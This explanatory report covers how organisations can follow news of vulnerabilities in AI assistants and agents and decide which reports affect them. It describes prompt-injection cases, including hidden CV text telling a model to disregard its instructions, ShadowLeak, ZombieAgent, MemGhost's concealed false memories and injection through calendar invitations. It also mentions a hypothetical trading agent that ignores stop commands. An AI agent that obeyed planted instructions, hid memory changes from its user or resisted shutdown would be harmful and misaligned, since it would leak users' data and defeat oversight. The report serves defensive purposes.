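# Keeping up with new attacks on AI tools and introducing the tools in stages

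## Why newly found weaknesses in AI tools are hard to keep up with

Security researchers keep finding new ways to make AI tools leak data or take actions that their users did not request, and organisations are already adopting those tools. These organisations have to follow the new findings and act on the ones that affect them. They also have to introduce each tool in stages, so that a weakness nobody has found yet exposes only a small part of their data. Although AI tools often fail in the same ways as other software, both jobs are harder because one common weakness has no complete repair and customers may not hear of a problem until months after researchers find it.

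An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of such a system. In an email assistant, for example, the model reads and produces text, and the surrounding software turns some of that output into actions. Tools carry out the actions, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. Data sources, such as the mailbox, a file store or the web, supply material for the model to read. Memory carries notes from one session to the next. Permissions determine which mailboxes, files and systems the tools can access. A connector is a link that lets the agent read from or act in another system.

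A language model receives everything as text, whether it comes from the developer, the user or a stranger. Prompt injection exploits this by using text to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts that text in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, and so needs no account on the system and no contact with its user.

David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article. A recruiter uses a model to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to his CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model may approve it because of the hidden text. This does little harm because the system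 can only score CVs, but the same weakness is serious in a system that has access to a mailbox and can send messages.

### Data and instructions

A software vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner does not permit. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary vulnerability at its source. SQL injection is the standard example. Programs use the language SQL to query databases, and a poorly written website builds its queries by pasting a visitor's text directly into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then get the database to run it. Programmers fix this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately as the value to fill it. The database never interprets that text as an instruction, whatever it contains.

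David C explained that a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and makes no inherent distinction between text that instructs and text that informs. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark outside material as data, or run a detector over incoming text. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data. David C therefore thought it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection. He based this on how current models work and did not offer it as proof about all future ones, but organisations buying tools today are buying current models.

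David C advised against waiting for a cure and recommended treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a trusted component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Ordinary software around the model should limit what it can do, whatever it has read. He also passed on a rule from an online exchange between two developers, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever supplied the text it is processing. Anyone can send an email, so if the rule were applied strictly, an assistant reading incoming mail would have no more power than a stranger, which would remove much of the reason for buying it. Most organisations will want to give it more power than that, and will then carry residual risk, the risk that remains after all chosen protections are in place. David C thought that an organisation unable to tolerate that risk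 may have picked the wrong use for a language model.

The history of SQL injection gives some idea of the timescale. Although the problem had a proper fix, attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the technique became known, because many websites had come to depend on SQL before their owners dealt with the weakness.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two attacks on ChatGPT show what happens when a vendor fixes one form of this kind of weakness. In February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends several minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users could connect it to their Gmail accounts. According to the timeline in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the security company's researchers told OpenAI on 18 June 2025 that a single email could make Deep Research send private data from the mailbox to an outside server, even if the user never opened the email. OpenAI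 fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced the finding on 18 September.

Eight days after that announcement, on 26 September, Radware reported a related attack to OpenAI. OpenAI had by then restricted the route earlier attacks had used to carry data out, but the researchers had found a way round the restriction. They could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so that the leak continued in later conversations. According to the timeline in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Bugcrowd, which received the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed the weakness on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Radware (2026) made the attack public on 8 January.

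OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak did not end the problem, and customers had no good way to judge whether the next fix would. TechRadar noted in *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* that Radware gave the date of OpenAI's fix but not how it worked. When a vendor says a weakness is "fixed", it may have removed a cause or blocked one path to the same result.

Both announcements came after the fixes, which is normal and sensible because an earlier announcement would have helped criminals. But even a customer who read every security bulletin on the day it appeared would have learnt of ShadowLeak about six weeks after OpenAI had closed it. The customer could not have detected the attack on its own equipment either, because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and the data never passed through the customer's network or appeared in its logs. Radware sells security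 products and has an interest in stressing this point, but the point follows from where the software runs. The January announcement's further claim that attackers "are already exploiting" the lack of visibility is less well supported. The company named no victim, and its researchers documented demonstrations, not the use of a vulnerability against a real target.

### Ten days in July 2026

A customer following one product could perhaps handle two such reports in half a year, but reports arrive for many products at once. On 20 July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) gathered four pieces of research from roughly ten days and presented them as four teams breaking AI agents in four ways. At least three of the four had less in common than the headline suggested.

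One such weakness was in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude model operate a web browser. The security company Manifold Security found that another extension could fake a user's click and start any of nine preset tasks, including some that read the user's email, latest document and calendar. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) explained that the code did not check whether a click came from a person, a cause unrelated to data and instructions inside a model. Manifold said that one line of code would fix it. The company rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 by default, when the user still had to approve the task, and 9.6 for users who had switched on a mode called "Act without asking". The flaw remained after Anthropic repaired an earlier one in the same extension. Manifold reported it on 21 May,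 and IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) recorded that the company could still exploit it eight versions later. There was no patch as of 14 July.

The attack in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a paper dated 6 July, does depend on the missing boundary. One email causes an agent to save a false note about its user, leave the change out of its reply, and use the note in later sessions. In one test, the note was about a higher daily limit on the user's payments. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reported that, over 56 test cases with the agent working in the background, the full attack succeeded in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's software. These were isolated benchmark runs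 that began with the email already in the inbox, and nobody tested whether it would have got past a spam filter. The percentages therefore measure how often the attack works once the email has arrived, not a firm's chance of suffering it.

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* measured how often connectors changed over six weeks. On average, one changed every nine minutes, or about 6,700 changes in total. A connector might, for instance, gain a new tool, wider permissions or the ability to write as well as read. These figures cover all the connectors in the study, and a firm using five of them would see a small fraction of the changes. Still, a firm that approved a connector in May cannot assume that it is unchanged in July.

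Later accounts exaggerated the cluster. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's monthly list, described four teams with working exploits against agents in production. That description doesn't fit a count of connector changes or a benchmark study. The list was more useful on what Constantin's examples share, which is agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. That combination makes both ordinary coding mistakes and prompt injections more damaging.

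July was not exceptional. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published one report a day, and by the middle of the month they covered ten products or product families, by Willison's count in *The Summer of Johann* (2025). A round-up by The Hacker News in January 2026 listed ZombieAgent beside weaknesses in more than a dozen other tools. Three days after Constantin's article, Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) disclosed a flaw, since fixed, that could set up an attacker's agent inside a company's ChatGPT workspace after one click on a link. On 22 September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described an attack affecting agents in five browser products. The number of reports measures how much an organisation has to read, although it partly reflects how many researchers are looking and does not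 measure how often criminals succeed.

### Three intervals

Three stretches of time determine how long a weakness leaves a customer exposed.

**From release to discovery**, the weakness exists but no researcher has reported it. For ShadowLeak, this period lasted at most about four months, counting from the launch of Deep Research. A criminal may find a flaw before researchers do and keep it secret. PromptArmor's count makes the starting point harder to define, since every change to a connector is a small release with its own interval.

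**Between discovery and fix**, the vendor knows about a flaw but its customers may not. OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and nearly twelve to fix ZombieAgent. Some flaws are never fixed. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity's researchers showed attacks on five AI browser tools, and SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reported that only Google had patched everything they sent it. The other vendors said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not think them worth fixing or had seen them before.

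After a vendor fixes a flaw, the fix still has to reach each customer's copy of the tool. This takes almost no time for a service such as ChatGPT, because the vendor updates its own servers, but it can take a long time for software on staff computers. For example, Adversa AI listed a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, that version 0.11.130 fixes. Every computer with an older version stays exposed until someone updates it.

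Consider a firm of 1,000 staff that is introducing an assistant able to read email and files and to send messages. It buys the assistant from a vendor and cannot repair the model itself. Its decisions affect the intervals unequally:

| The firm's decision | Interval | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources of news to follow | Discovery to fix; fix to installation | Earlier action, provided that the report is already public |
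| Which reports to act on | Discovery to fix | Less harm, for instance by switching off a connector until the vendor has a repair |
| How to test the assistant before admitting it | Release to discovery | A shorter interval for weaknesses in the firm's own set-up |
| How fast to widen access, stage by stage | Release to discovery; discovery to fix | Less harm, because an unknown weakness reaches fewer mailboxes and fewer actions |
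| What to monitor and when to pull the tool back | Release to discovery; discovery to fix | Less harm, where the firm can see what the assistant does |
| When to install updates | Fix to installation | A shorter interval, directly under the firm's control |

News would have helped this firm a good deal in the Claude for Chrome case, because the report came out before any patch and staff could have switched off "Act without asking" the same day. It would not have helped against ShadowLeak in the summer of 2025. That attack would have put every mailbox the firm had connected to Deep Research that June within an attacker's reach, whether that was all 1,000 or only 30 for a trial.

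## Choosing sources of news about AI vulnerabilities

Researchers who find a vulnerability in an AI tool usually tell the vendor first. The vendor may then publish an advisory, which describes the vulnerability and what to do about it. Someone may also request a number for the vulnerability on the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and analysts at a US agency may add details that other firms' security software can use. If criminals use the vulnerability against a real target, another US agency may add it to a list of exploited vulnerabilities. A report about an AI tool can stop at any of these steps, so a firm that reads only the official lists will miss some vulnerabilities that affect its assistant.

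### Reports that vendors turn away

Disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to the vendor and later to the public. Many vendors publish a policy on which reports they accept, and some run a bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for valid ones. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories; Gartner is a technology research company. They looked for policies on bug bounty platforms, in the contact files that websites publish for security researchers, and through web searches, and found 168 documents, some of them only an email address with a few lines of text.

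The researchers could find no channel for reports at the other 96 vendors (36%). Only 48 of all the vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that supply models, 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science platforms. A firm that buys its assistant from a large model developer can therefore expect somebody to receive reports about the model, but it should check whether the smaller companies that supply its connectors have a channel.

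Among policies that did mention AI, vendors most readily accepted weaknesses described by their effect. Unauthorised data access was in scope in all nine mentions. Prompt injection was in scope in ten mentions and out of scope in four. Jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules, was in scope in three and out of scope in eight. Hallucination, where a model presents something false as fact, was in scope in one and out of scope in six. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the wording of a vulnerability report matters. A vendor that excludes "prompt injection" may still accept the same attack if the researcher shows that it leaks another customer's data.

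Google explained its exclusions by noting that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may not be feasible. OpenAI said in its policy that model security issues do not suit bug bounties because developers cannot fix them directly as separate flaws. It offered another channel for reporting them, but no reward.

The policies also lagged behind research. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copies a model by querying it, but Piao and colleagues found no vendor that put such attacks in scope until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection, which the software company Asana accepted as early as 2020. About 70% of mentions of AI in the policies dated from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of recorded AI incidents and 46% of academic papers, which had started to accumulate earlier.

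This lag is in written policies, and vendors may handle reports better than their policies suggest. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy did not mention AI weaknesses. The study had no access to private programmes or internal testing. Its data ends in August 2025, when vendors were still revising their policies quickly, so the 18% figure may already be too low.

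Even a vendor with a working channel for vulnerability reports can decide that a report describes no flaw. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described how a user with few privileges could hide instructions in a record in that software. When a more senior colleague's AI agent read the record, the agent could enlist a second agent with greater powers and carry out the instructions with the colleague's access. The default settings let the agents find and call on one another. ServiceNow replied that this was intended behaviour and updated its documentation.

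A customer waiting for a patch would have waited indefinitely, but administrators could have reduced the risk the same day by separating the agents or requiring a person to approve their actions. The useful news was in a researcher's article and a changed page of documentation, so a firm that follows only advisories about fixes will miss such cases.

Reports also get lost when a weakness affects several companies. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. A researcher whose attack worked on several vendors' models had to find out where to report it and complete a different form for each recipient. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only eight of the 12 systems coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. Most forms had a field for the model's name but none for details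 that developers needed, such as the model's version and whether the person had used it through a website or inside another product.

Longpre and colleagues propose a single reporting form, built with help from vulnerability coordinators, incident databases and model developers. Its questions depend on the type of problem, and one report can go to several developers and databases. The form could shorten the time before a second vendor learns of a shared weakness, but it would not require that vendor to accept the report or tell its customers.

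### CVE and the National Vulnerability Database

A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a flaw. Without one, a firm reading an advisory, a news article and a scanner's output may not realise that all three concern the same problem. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025), over 460 organisations can assign CVE numbers. The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE programme, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it.

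CVE is growing fast. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new records in 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A separate count by CVE.ICU stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts had already passed a full-year forecast of 96,000 cited by O'Flaherty (2026) in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*.

Most of the increase does not concern AI tools. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of it to people using AI to search software of every kind for flaws. The exact share is uncertain, since NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reported that VulnCheck had counted only 1,061 flaws formally credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year. More than 300 new records a day is too many for anyone to read, so a firm has to filter them by the names of the products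 it uses.

MITRE has acknowledged inaccurate publication times in 87% of its own recent CVE records, according to *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026). MITRE plans to retire the system responsible in 2027. Until then, a firm measuring how long it took to act on a flaw should count from the day it received the news.

Analysts working for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) add details to CVE records in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), such as a severity score and a list of affected product versions. Scanning software can compare that list with the programs on a firm's computers and raise an alert when they match. If nobody supplies the list, the scanner may miss the vulnerability even though the record is public.

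NIST once aimed to analyse every record. It fell badly behind in 2024, after its contract with the analysts lapsed, and by the end of 2025 more than 27,000 records were waiting. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that a US government watchdog traced the backlog partly to NIST's failure to have a new contractor ready, despite two years' notice that it would need one. The watchdog also found that analysts spent much of their time calculating severity scores, although nearly 80% of submissions already included one.

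NIST itself stressed the volume of work. Its analysts completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. NIST (2026) therefore announced that from 15 April it would give priority to only some records. The three priority groups, as Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) listed them, are:

- vulnerabilities on CISA's list of those that attackers have exploited
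- vulnerabilities in software that the US federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in "critical software", which a US executive order defines by category.

Everything else still enters the database, but NIST labels it lowest priority and sets no date for analysing it. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has provided one. It moved the older backlog, about 29,000 records by NDTV's count, into the unscheduled group. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record, and staff will do it "as resources allow".

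It is therefore unclear whether many AI tools qualify. The critical software categories include operating systems, web browsers, identity systems and remote access tools, but not AI assistants, agent frameworks or connectors. Some AI products will qualify anyway, such as AI browsers, which count as web browsers, and several of the best-known assistants, which federal agencies use. A connector from a small company is less likely to qualify unless criminals have already exploited it, and its customers would then find out late.

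NIST acknowledged that its criteria may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities. The example firm should therefore not treat a clean scan as evidence that its assistant has no known flaws. It can save a search of CVE records for the names of the assistant, its vendor and every connector, which works even if nobody has added the product list to a record.

Both systems are being improved, but the work has not yet changed what a firm can rely on. CISA has published a framework for more accurate CVE records, and *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that NIST was asking how to modernise the NVD. Switching to another database would not remove the dependence on CVE. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* pointed out, the European Union's vulnerability database is itself based on CVE numbers, and the US government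 has been the CVE programme's only funder. That funding nearly lapsed in 2025.

### Flaws that attackers have used

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list is short enough to follow in full. The agency added 245 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 283 in 2026 by early November, or about three for every 1,000 new CVE records, according to NDTV. VulnCheck had added 1,363 to its own list during 2026, nearly five times as many as CISA, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, up from 127 in all of 2025.

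These organisations count different things and apply different standards of evidence, so their totals can differ without contradicting each other. They agree that exploitation has risen in 2026 and that attackers use only a small share of the flaws researchers find, so a list of exploited flaws is a better daily alert than the CVE list.

CISA adds a vulnerability to its list of exploited vulnerabilities only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and there is a clear action for users to take. A prompt injection against a service on the vendor's own servers may have no CVE number, and customers may have nothing to install, so attackers could use it for months without it ever appearing on the list. The list therefore covers the firm's browsers, servers and laptops well, including the AI software on them, but covers hosted assistants poorly.

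### Databases made for AI

Several organisations have tried to build an equivalent of CVE for AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews these efforts for the telecoms company Orange. Threat intelligence is the information defenders collect and share about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. The team searched Google Scholar and Scopus with six sets of keywords, such as "AI vulnerabilities" and "AI incidents", followed the references in the papers they found, and organised what they learnt about each data source. They do not say how many papers they screened or how they chose which to keep, so another team could not easily repeat the review. Readers can check its counts of public entries more easily than its overall judgements.

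The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the nearest equivalent to CVE by name. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on its website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and ten reports of concrete cases, only two of them from 2025. AVID also covers much more than security. One 2025 entry concerns a model that judged the same neutral sentence about a film differently depending on the country named in it, which a user had pointed out on Twitter in March 2022. The entry is a reasonable record of bias, but it would not help a firm that wants to know whether somebody can steal its email, and the three-year delay makes AVID unsuitable as a source of news.

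The AI Incident Database is far larger, with 5,499 reports of 1,366 separate incidents as of March 2026. Volunteers and staff record cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, including a fatal accident with a self-driving car and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match. Almost every entry has basic facts such as the date and the organisation that deployed the system. The fields for the type of harm, the cause and the attacker's intent are optional, and contributors fill them in inconsistently, so a search by technical cause will miss many incidents.

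The database also depends on press reports and public submissions. Piao and colleagues, who used it in a comparison with disclosure policies, warned that security flaws may be missing because vendors fix them quietly or nobody detects the attacker. They found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving the vendors they studied. The database can help a firm think about what its assistant might do wrong in front of a customer, but it seldom contains news of a weakness that the firm can act on right away.

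MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the methods attackers use against AI systems. It follows the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a model, through gaining access, to stealing data or altering results. Because it resembles ATT&CK, MITRE's established catalogue for ordinary computer systems, it fits into tools security teams already have. Krawczyk and colleagues judged ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable of the sources they reviewed. This is an informed opinion about the contents, since they did not test how well any of the sources helped defenders.

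The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes two short lists of risks. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first. Its Top 10 for agents, released in December 2025, begins with attacks that change an agent's goal. Like ATLAS, the lists describe kinds of attack and do not track flaws in named products. They are useful because they provide a shared vocabulary. The bug bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added the language model list to their reporting categories, so the same terms appear in vendors' policies and researchers' reports. A firm can also use ATLAS and the OWASP lists to plan its own tests.

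The review found the worst data quality in more specialised collections. It relied on an evaluation by the security company HiddenLayer of prompt injection datasets, which developers use to build and test filters. HiddenLayer recommended four of them, advised caution with two and advised against five. One of the rejected datasets had 602,000 samples but no labels to show which were attacks. Lists of malicious model files were more dependable but covered few cases. They matter to firms that download models and run them on their own computers, but hardly at all to firms that rent an assistant from a vendor.

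Ordinary threat intelligence can often warn of an attack by its traces, such as the fingerprint of a file or the address of a criminal's server. But an attacker can reword an email containing a prompt injection in countless ways, so it has no fixed fingerprint. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest techniques for finding similar files and data instead of identical ones, but as directions for research. For now, a feed of known bad files and addresses will give the example firm little protection against prompt injection.

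### Researchers, agencies and sharing groups

Research blogs and preprints (papers published before peer review) are often the first public source, as they were for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. They also produce the most noise, because researchers choose the conditions of their demonstrations and a preprint may test a version that the vendor has since replaced. News articles help filter this material, but before acting, a firm should check the original report for the product version, the settings and the access the attacker needed.

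National agencies are slower and more selective. The joint guidance on agents from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, and David C's article for the UK's NCSC, explain whole classes of weakness and how to limit the damage. This advice stays useful for longer than a report on one product, and a manager can cite it when asking for money. It does not warn a firm that a particular connector has just become unsafe. The agencies issue alerts for that purpose, but mostly about flaws that attackers are already exploiting in widely used software.

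In many industries, firms also belong to an information sharing and analysis centre, where members exchange warnings in confidence. A bank may learn of an attack on another bank well before it becomes public. These centres depend on members noticing attacks and being willing to describe them, so they would have had little to share about an attack like ShadowLeak.

Governments have begun requiring or organising information sharing to address such gaps. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in software or devices they sell in the EU. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users.

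It is too early to judge whether this works. By mid-November the duty had been in force for two months. Manufacturers send notifications to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to a public list. A fair test would be whether users hear from manufacturers sooner. The act also covers products more fully than services, so a hosted assistant may fall partly or wholly outside it.

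The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre for sharing information about AI security. Membership could help firms in different industries that use the same few assistants. The example firm should leave the centre out of its arrangements until it can join and receive warnings.

A case in Australia shows the need for faster notification. In September 2026, OpenAI told Australia about access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, that had occurred in June. Until then, a database that depends on public reports could have recorded the event only if somebody else had noticed it. The vendor is the customer's best source for incidents that only the vendor can see, so it is best to agree on how quickly it must report them before signing the contract.

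The table compares the sources by what the example firm could expect from each.

| Source | What it records | Size or version | Speed | Main gap for AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor advisories | Flaws that the vendor accepts | Varies by vendor | Usually with or after the fix | Behaviour the vendor considers intended; quiet fixes on its servers |
| CVE | Publicly disclosed software flaws | About 100,000 new records in 2026 by mid-November | Varies; some publication dates are wrong | Flaws for which nobody requests a number |
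| NVD | CVE records with added product details | Nearly 42,000 records analysed in 2025 | No set date outside the priority groups | Product details for many assistants and connectors |
| CISA's exploited list | Flaws that attackers have used | 283 added in 2026 by early November | After evidence of exploitation | Hosted services with nothing for customers to install |
| AVID | AI weaknesses, including bias and poor performance | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports | Three years in one case | Most products now on sale |
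| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' methods | A catalogue that MITRE keeps updating | After researchers document a method | Flaws in named products |
| OWASP lists | Ten main risks in each list | 2025 edition for language models; December 2025 list for agents | Occasional new editions | Flaws in named products |
| AI Incident Database | Harm and near-harm involving AI | 1,366 incidents by March 2026 | After press coverage or a public submission | Attacks that nobody has noticed or reported |
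| Preprints and research blogs | Demonstrated attacks | No single list | Often first | Whether criminals use the attack |
| National agencies | Guidance and alerts | No single list | Slow for guidance, faster for alerts | Most flaws in individual AI products |
| Sharing groups | Members' warnings | Varies by industry | Sometimes before publication | Attacks that members cannot see or will not discuss |

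### A reading list for the firm

How often the firm needs to read depends partly on how soon attackers act. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, and that it has shortened further since the summer. Weekly reading is frequent enough for a typical case but not for the fastest ones. Clubic described an attempt to exploit a flaw in a refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaw appeared in the NVD. The firm therefore needs automatic alerts for exploited flaws and for its own products, with somebody on duty to receive them. It can leave the rest for a fixed time each week.

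The list below assumes one assistant with five connectors. The hours are a starting estimate that the firm should adjust after a month or two.

| What to read | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Security notices, release notes and changed documentation from the assistant's vendor and the connector suppliers | 1.25 |
| Alerts from a saved CVE search for those products | 0.5 |
| CISA's exploited list and alerts from the national cybersecurity agency | 0.5 |
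| Two research blogs and one security news site, with the original report for anything relevant | 1 |
| Messages from the industry's sharing group, if the firm belongs to one | 0.5 |
| New editions of the OWASP lists and changes to ATLAS, in one three-hour session each quarter | 0.25 |
| **Total** | **4** |

Vendor material gets the most time because it is the only source likely to cover a new permission or a changed default setting, and because of cases like ServiceNow's. AVID is not on the list. The AI Incident Database is useful when the firm is considering a new use for the assistant. One named person should do the reading and keep a short log of what arrived, when, and who received it. A deputy should cover holidays.

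The firm can also improve its sources before it buys. It should ask each supplier where researchers can report a flaw, whether its reporting policy covers prompt injection, and whether it announces fixes it makes on its own servers. It should also ask for a contract that sets a deadline for telling customers about unauthorised access to their data. A supplier with no reporting channel, like 36% of those in the study by Piao and colleagues, may not hear of a weakness until an attacker has used it, and the customer could not make up for that by reading more news.

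## Deciding whether a new report affects the organisation

Most of the reports the firm finds in its four hours of weekly reading will concern products it does not use. To pick out the ones that matter, it needs an inventory of its AI tools that is detailed enough to compare against a report. Triage means deciding which reports need action, how soon and by whom. It takes minutes with a good inventory, but without one the firm would mostly be guessing.

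### What to record about each tool

A product's name is not enough to decide whether a report affects the organisation, because the same assistant can be harmless in one firm and dangerous in another. In version 0.8 of its guide to scoring agents' risks, OWASP calls for a central list of the tools agents can use, with their capabilities, permissions and usage policies. The table applies that idea to the example firm, which has so far connected its assistant to 30 mailboxes.

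| Field | What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who can decide to restrict the tool | Head of IT operations, with a deputy |
| Vendor | The company and its security contact | Vendor's security address; 72-hour notice clause in the contract |
| Model and version | The model, and the version of any software on staff computers | Hosted; the vendor chooses the model; last confirmed on 2 November |
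| Connectors | Each connector, its supplier and the date of the last permissions check | Mailbox, calendar, file store, chat, customer records |
| Data reached | Everything the tool can read, including shared files | 30 mailboxes and every file those 30 people can open |
| Actions allowed | What the tool can change or send | Send messages to any address; create calendar events |
| Credentials | The accounts and access tokens the tool uses | Permission delegated by each user, renewed automatically |
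| Off switch | The steps, who may take them and how long they take | Revoke all access in the sign-in system; two administrators; 10 minutes |

Firms often underestimate how much data a tool can reach. If somebody once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, the assistant can read it through any of the 30 accounts. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre wrote for public bodies, warns that agents often hold elevated credentials and connect to databases and operational systems. An attacker who controls such an agent may be able to do more than any employee who uses it.

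The off switch must work even if the agent misbehaves. OWASP describes an imagined trading agent that ignores commands to stop, so staff have to disconnect it from the network. With a hosted assistant, the firm should revoke the assistant's credentials in the firm's own sign-in system, because removing the icon from staff computers may leave its access to the mailboxes in place.

### Bills of materials for AI software

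A flawed component may sit inside a product with a different name. A firm can look for it in the product's software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program and their versions. A bill of materials for AI adds the model and where it came from, the data used to train or adjust it, the tools it can call and sometimes its standing instructions. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common formats, both have fields for models and datasets.

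*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, shows why the standing instructions belong on the list. In one scenario, an agent in a shopping system must raise an alert whenever a proposed payment exceeds the user's limit. An update changes only that agent's instructions, and the agent begins to accept exceptions that seem justified. A dishonest shop then supplies a justification, and a user who wanted a camera for at most $50 authorises up to $80. The model and the code could be the same before and after the update. The researchers recommend giving instructions, thresholds and tool permissions version numbers, and recording where every change came from.

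The example firm can produce a bill of materials for software it builds or installs. It has to ask the vendor for its hosted assistant's bill of materials, and the vendor may refuse or change the model the following week. A bill of materials also leaves out what the firm has allowed the tool to do, so it can supplement the inventory but not replace it.

### Finding tools that nobody approved

The inventory will also miss tools that staff adopted on their own. In half of the organisations that answered NCSC-IE's survey, only some staff had access to cloud-based language models, and the agency thought this limited access encouraged unapproved use in some of those organisations. Most firms already keep three kinds of record that will reveal much of the unapproved use.

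Network records list the internet addresses that the firm's computers contact, so searching them for the addresses of known AI services shows which services staff visit and roughly how much they upload. The search misses AI use on personal phones and home networks. It may also miss an AI feature inside an approved product, because the traffic goes to that product's usual address.

Identity records come from the system that staff use to sign in to their work accounts. When an employee lets an outside application read her mailbox, the system records the application and the permissions she granted. The firm should start with these records, since an application with standing access to a mailbox can do harm while nobody is using it. The records don't show when an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot through a personal account.

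Expense claims and card statements show paid subscriptions, often with the name of the person who can explain what the tool is for, but they miss free tools. The firm should also list the extensions in staff browsers, given the Claude for Chrome flaw. It should add every tool it finds to the inventory straight away, marked as unapproved, because a flaw in an unapproved tool can leak as much data as a flaw in an approved one.

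### Six questions, in order

The inventory answers the first three questions below in a few minutes. The other three require some reading.

1. **Do we run it?** Compare the report with product names, versions, connectors and bills of materials. If the answer is no, log the report and close it. If nobody knows, the report stays open until somebody finds out.
2. **Can outsiders put text in front of it?** Email is the obvious route, and calendars are easier to overlook. The Hacker News described how Miggo Security hid instructions in a calendar invitation, which Google's Gemini read when the user asked about her schedule. For an ordinary coding flaw, ask whether an outsider can reach the faulty part in any other way.
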